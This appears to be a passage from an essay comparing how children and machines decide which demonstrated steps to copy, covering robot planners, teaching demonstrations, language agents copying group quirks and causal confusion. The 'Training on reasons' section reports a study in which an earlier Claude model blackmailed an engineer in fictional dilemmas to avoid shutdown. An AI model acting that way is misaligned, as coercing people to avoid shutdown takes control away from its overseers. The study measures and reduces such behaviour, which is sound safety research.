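Zandonati and colleagues tested the system on 35 simulated tasks in which an agent pushes shapes around a tabletop. The comparison system used the same kind of vision-language model and could revise its own answers, but had no planner to score them. The table shows the share of new scenes in which each system did the right thing.

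| Tasks | With planner scores | Without planner scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Tasks that also involve conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

They also tested the system on a real robot arm, using four long tidying and sorting tasks. It found the right program for three of the four, with either one or three demonstrations. Its plans were right in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, only 10 per cent were right after three demonstrations, and the system never found the right program. Four tasks are too few to establish a general success rate, but the drop without the scores agrees with the simulated results. These figures cover only the plans, and the arm sometimes missed or dropped things when carrying them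 out.

The method has the same weakness as the Bayesian separation of necessity from convention. Its planner works with fixed assumptions about how objects behave. If rapping the lid of a biscuit jar releases a hidden catch that those assumptions leave out, the method treats the rap as wasteful and infers that the demonstrator wanted to do it for its own sake. The robot would copy the rap and get its biscuit, but it would also rap the lids of jars that have no catch. Even a good explanation of the demonstrator's intention therefore doesn't show whether a step is necessary.

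### Demonstrations meant to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. People who are showing someone how to do it behave differently, as Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) found in *Showing versus Doing*, research that dates from 2016. Their model applies the idea of a helpful teacher, which Buchsbaum's group used for the musical toy, to a whole path of actions. The observer in the model assumes that the person is just doing the task:

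P(actions | reward, showing) ∝ P(reward | actions, for the observer)^α

where α measures how carefully the person picks the most informative actions.

In the first experiment, 59 adults moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal and others for how well a partner would do after watching them. The second group more often took a route that made the goal obvious early, on an average of 1.8 of three trials against 1.1 for the first group, although arriving at the goal would have identified it anyway.

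The second experiment used coloured tiles, some safe and others that carried a penalty for stepping on them. The 58 participants knew which were which. Those showing the task walked on several colours of safe tile and often went back and forth, returning to squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those just doing it. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard learning algorithm. It recovered the true values of the tiles better from the paths of people who were showing, even though it was built on the assumption that people are just doing the task.

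Wandering carried almost no penalty in this game, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. If every step took effort, a standard algorithm might explain the wandering by adding a reward for it, as the learner with the "tapped" feature did. Teaching helps a machine most when the machine can identify which parts of a demonstration were included to teach it.

But a machine that expects teaching when there is none may do worse still. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a robot that mistakes a teacher for someone just doing the task with a robot that mistakes someone just doing the task for a teacher. The paper proves that the second mistake always has the worse result in games where the robot and the person share the same payoff. This makes sense for the tap, because a robot that assumes each movement carries a message will find messages in movements that are only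 habits.

A newer approach models both the learner and the demonstrator. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot first models a simple learner that assumes people are just doing the task. It then models a person who knows about this learner and acts partly to inform it, and uses that second model to interpret the real person's actions. For the problems the paper considers, further layers of this reasoning bring no improvement.

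Causal confusion can persist even when the teaching is good. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a robot study in which machines needed fewer examples when people tried to be instructive, but could still learn the wrong reward. A teacher can make the goal clearer and still leave an accidental feature in every example.

### Language models among people with habits

Researchers first compared children and language models on simpler questions than which steps to copy. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued that such models are best understood as a technology for passing on what people have already written, like print or libraries. They asked children aged 3 to 7, adults and several models to solve everyday problems without the usual tool, such as holding a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve. The choices included a coffee lid, which goes with the sleeve but doesn't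 help, and a plant pot, which would work.

Children chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. The models were almost as good as people at judging which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the one that would work. The models also had trouble working out which blocks set off a machine, whereas 4-year-olds discovered this by experimenting.

These results come from GPT-3.5 and other models of that time, so they are little evidence of what current models can do. Yiu and colleagues also tested only invention and causal discovery. They left whether a model can tell a useful step from a useless one as a question for later research, noting that children's imitation reflects goals and causes as well as faithful copying.

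*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) comes closer to that question. It describes language-model agents that learned by trial and reward to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a program. During training, the factual questions came with a pair of tags for the answer. When the researchers added the same tags to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. No demonstrator had misled it, but like the driver with the dashboard, it had learned to act on a cue that merely accompanied the right reason for acting.

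*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied copying directly by putting a newcomer, a small language model, into a group with two other agents that discussed difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule, such as including a lightning bolt or writing "drendal" for "and". Otherwise they replied only "No response." The others' reasoning made the newcomer's answers more accurate, so it had a reason to learn the rule.

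A newcomer that could only look back over earlier discussions rarely learned the rule, even with a more capable model. The researchers therefore added a separate component that rewrote each message to fit what it had inferred about the group. This helped, especially with rules that required only adding a symbol, but the newcomer still followed rules about exact counts only 17 per cent of the time.

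The researchers then gave the other agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The components that followed the real rule best also copied the most quirks, and many copied the quirks more often than the rule. One inferred that every message must contain the lightning bolt, which was the only real rule, along with a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

The researchers then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as starting with a sonnet, so copying a quirk left less room for the rest of the message. With the strongest of the models used for the rewriting, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with the children in the 2016 study by Keupp's group, who copied less when copying had a drawback.

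The contrast is real, but the machines were at some disadvantage. One component's instructions were to make its message consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, which amounts to an instruction to copy the quirks. Another received only conversations among agents that followed the rule, and no messages that the group had rejected. The two components that could use such rejections copied fewer quirks but still copied some. The drop in accuracy is also indirect evidence, since long-winded examples might lower a model's accuracy in other ways.

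A language model did tell a rule from a harmless habit in NormGym, where a red cross marked each offence. In the group discussions, silence could have been a response to any part of a long message, so the clarity of the feedback may matter as much as the learner. The experiment with the quirks also used mainly small and medium-sized models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

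### Training on reasons

A learner that knows why a demonstrator did something should be better able to judge what to do when the situation changes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An earlier Claude model sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained it further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

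| What the model trained on | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

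Training on examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situations as the test made little difference, but adding reasons to the examples helped much more. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set with a small fraction of the text, even though in them a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on cases like the test had improved the test scores without a similar improvement elsewhere.

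The examples with reasons also differed in other ways, so the results don't show that the model had been copying actions and now understood the reasons for them. As the last step in making the advice examples, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewrite, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, even though the examples still gave advice about dilemmas. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, and better answers may differ in more than their reasons.

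Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why some of their methods work. They also found that varying the training conversations by adding descriptions of tools improved the model's behaviour in the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

The comparison with children is also limited because the training text stated the reasons, so the model did not have to infer them. An infant who watches a woman light a lamp with her forehead gets no explanation, and neither does a robot that watches a silent demonstrator.

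### What to record along with the movements

The findings from children and machines suggest that engineers who collect demonstrations should record what the demonstrator was unable to do as well as what the demonstrator did. Infants copied the head touch less often when the adult's hands were busy holding a blanket, but a learner can't make that distinction if the recording leaves out the blanket.

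A record of a demonstrator's constraint can mislead a cloner that treats it as another input. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated robot crosses a windy maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. Cloners that used the compass steered into walls when the wind changed, while causal methods ignored it and got through the maze. A constraint is more useful to a planner, which can use it to infer what else the demonstrator could have done.

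Engineers should also mark which demonstrations were meant to teach. Infants in the experiment by Király's group copied selectively only when the adult addressed them, and adults change their movements when they know that someone will learn from them. Adding a label during recording takes almost no effort. If the label is missing, the proof about literal and pedagogic humans suggests treating the person as just doing the task.

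Varied demonstrations teach more than repeated ones, provided the right things vary. Preschoolers left out an action on the musical toy after seeing that the music still played when the action changed. Machines need the same kind of evidence. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and nothing in its training will reveal the mistake. More demonstrations would help only if the bowl were somewhere else in a few of them.

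One robot experiment shows how specific this variation has to be. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in its training, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour, and the robot learned to rely on the colour. The researchers used one method to identify the demonstrations responsible for failures, then rebalanced the training set, and the robot succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Another method had wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was the real reason to choose one movement over the other.

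Designers who can choose how each trial begins can create such variation on purpose. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses different starting conditions to find misleading inputs and hide them from the machine, without asking the expert further questions. In two simple simulated control tasks, the resulting machine performed almost as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

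Finally, a machine should store conventions separately from rewards. Children object when a puppet skips a useless step in a game, but they copy such a step less in another context or when it causes a loss. The reward learner in the tap example cannot expect the step in one setting and drop it in another, because it has only one number for how much people like tapping. A separate record could include who follows the convention, where it holds and how people react to a breach. The machine could then tap among people who expect tapping and stop elsewhere. The experiment with the quirks suggests basing this record on what a group enforces rather than on what its members happen to do.

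### Where the comparison with children fails

The evidence about infants is too uncertain to base a machine's design on. The head-touch effect is probably smaller than it first seemed, and an engineer who built a robot to match the average infant would copy a pattern that nobody has fully explained. But the inference from a free choice is still sound, whether or not a 14-month-old can make it.

A larger difference is that children have social motives, so a child and a cloner may tap the box for different reasons. Some children copy a step they call silly, and many seem to want to follow a rule or be like someone. For such a child, tapping the box is part of the goal. A cloner has no such aim. It taps because its training rewarded accurate prediction, and it would also reproduce the demonstrator's sneezes if they were common enough.

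Children's selectivity in copying is a risky benchmark for machines. A robot that always leaves out useless steps would do well on a puzzle box, but it would also skip customs that people expect it to follow, such as taking off shoes at the door. A child who copies every step may still understand how the box works. To compare children and machines, researchers would need to test what each expects when someone leaves out a step, both about the box and about how other people will react.

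Children and machines also learn under different conditions. Most children in these experiments saw a few demonstrations and could then handle the box. Zandonati and colleagues note that cloning a robot skill usually takes hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and the machine often cannot try anything until training is over. A child who is unsure whether a tap is needed can find out in seconds by trying to open the box without it, whereas a machine that learns only from recordings can find out only if one of the demonstrators did so.
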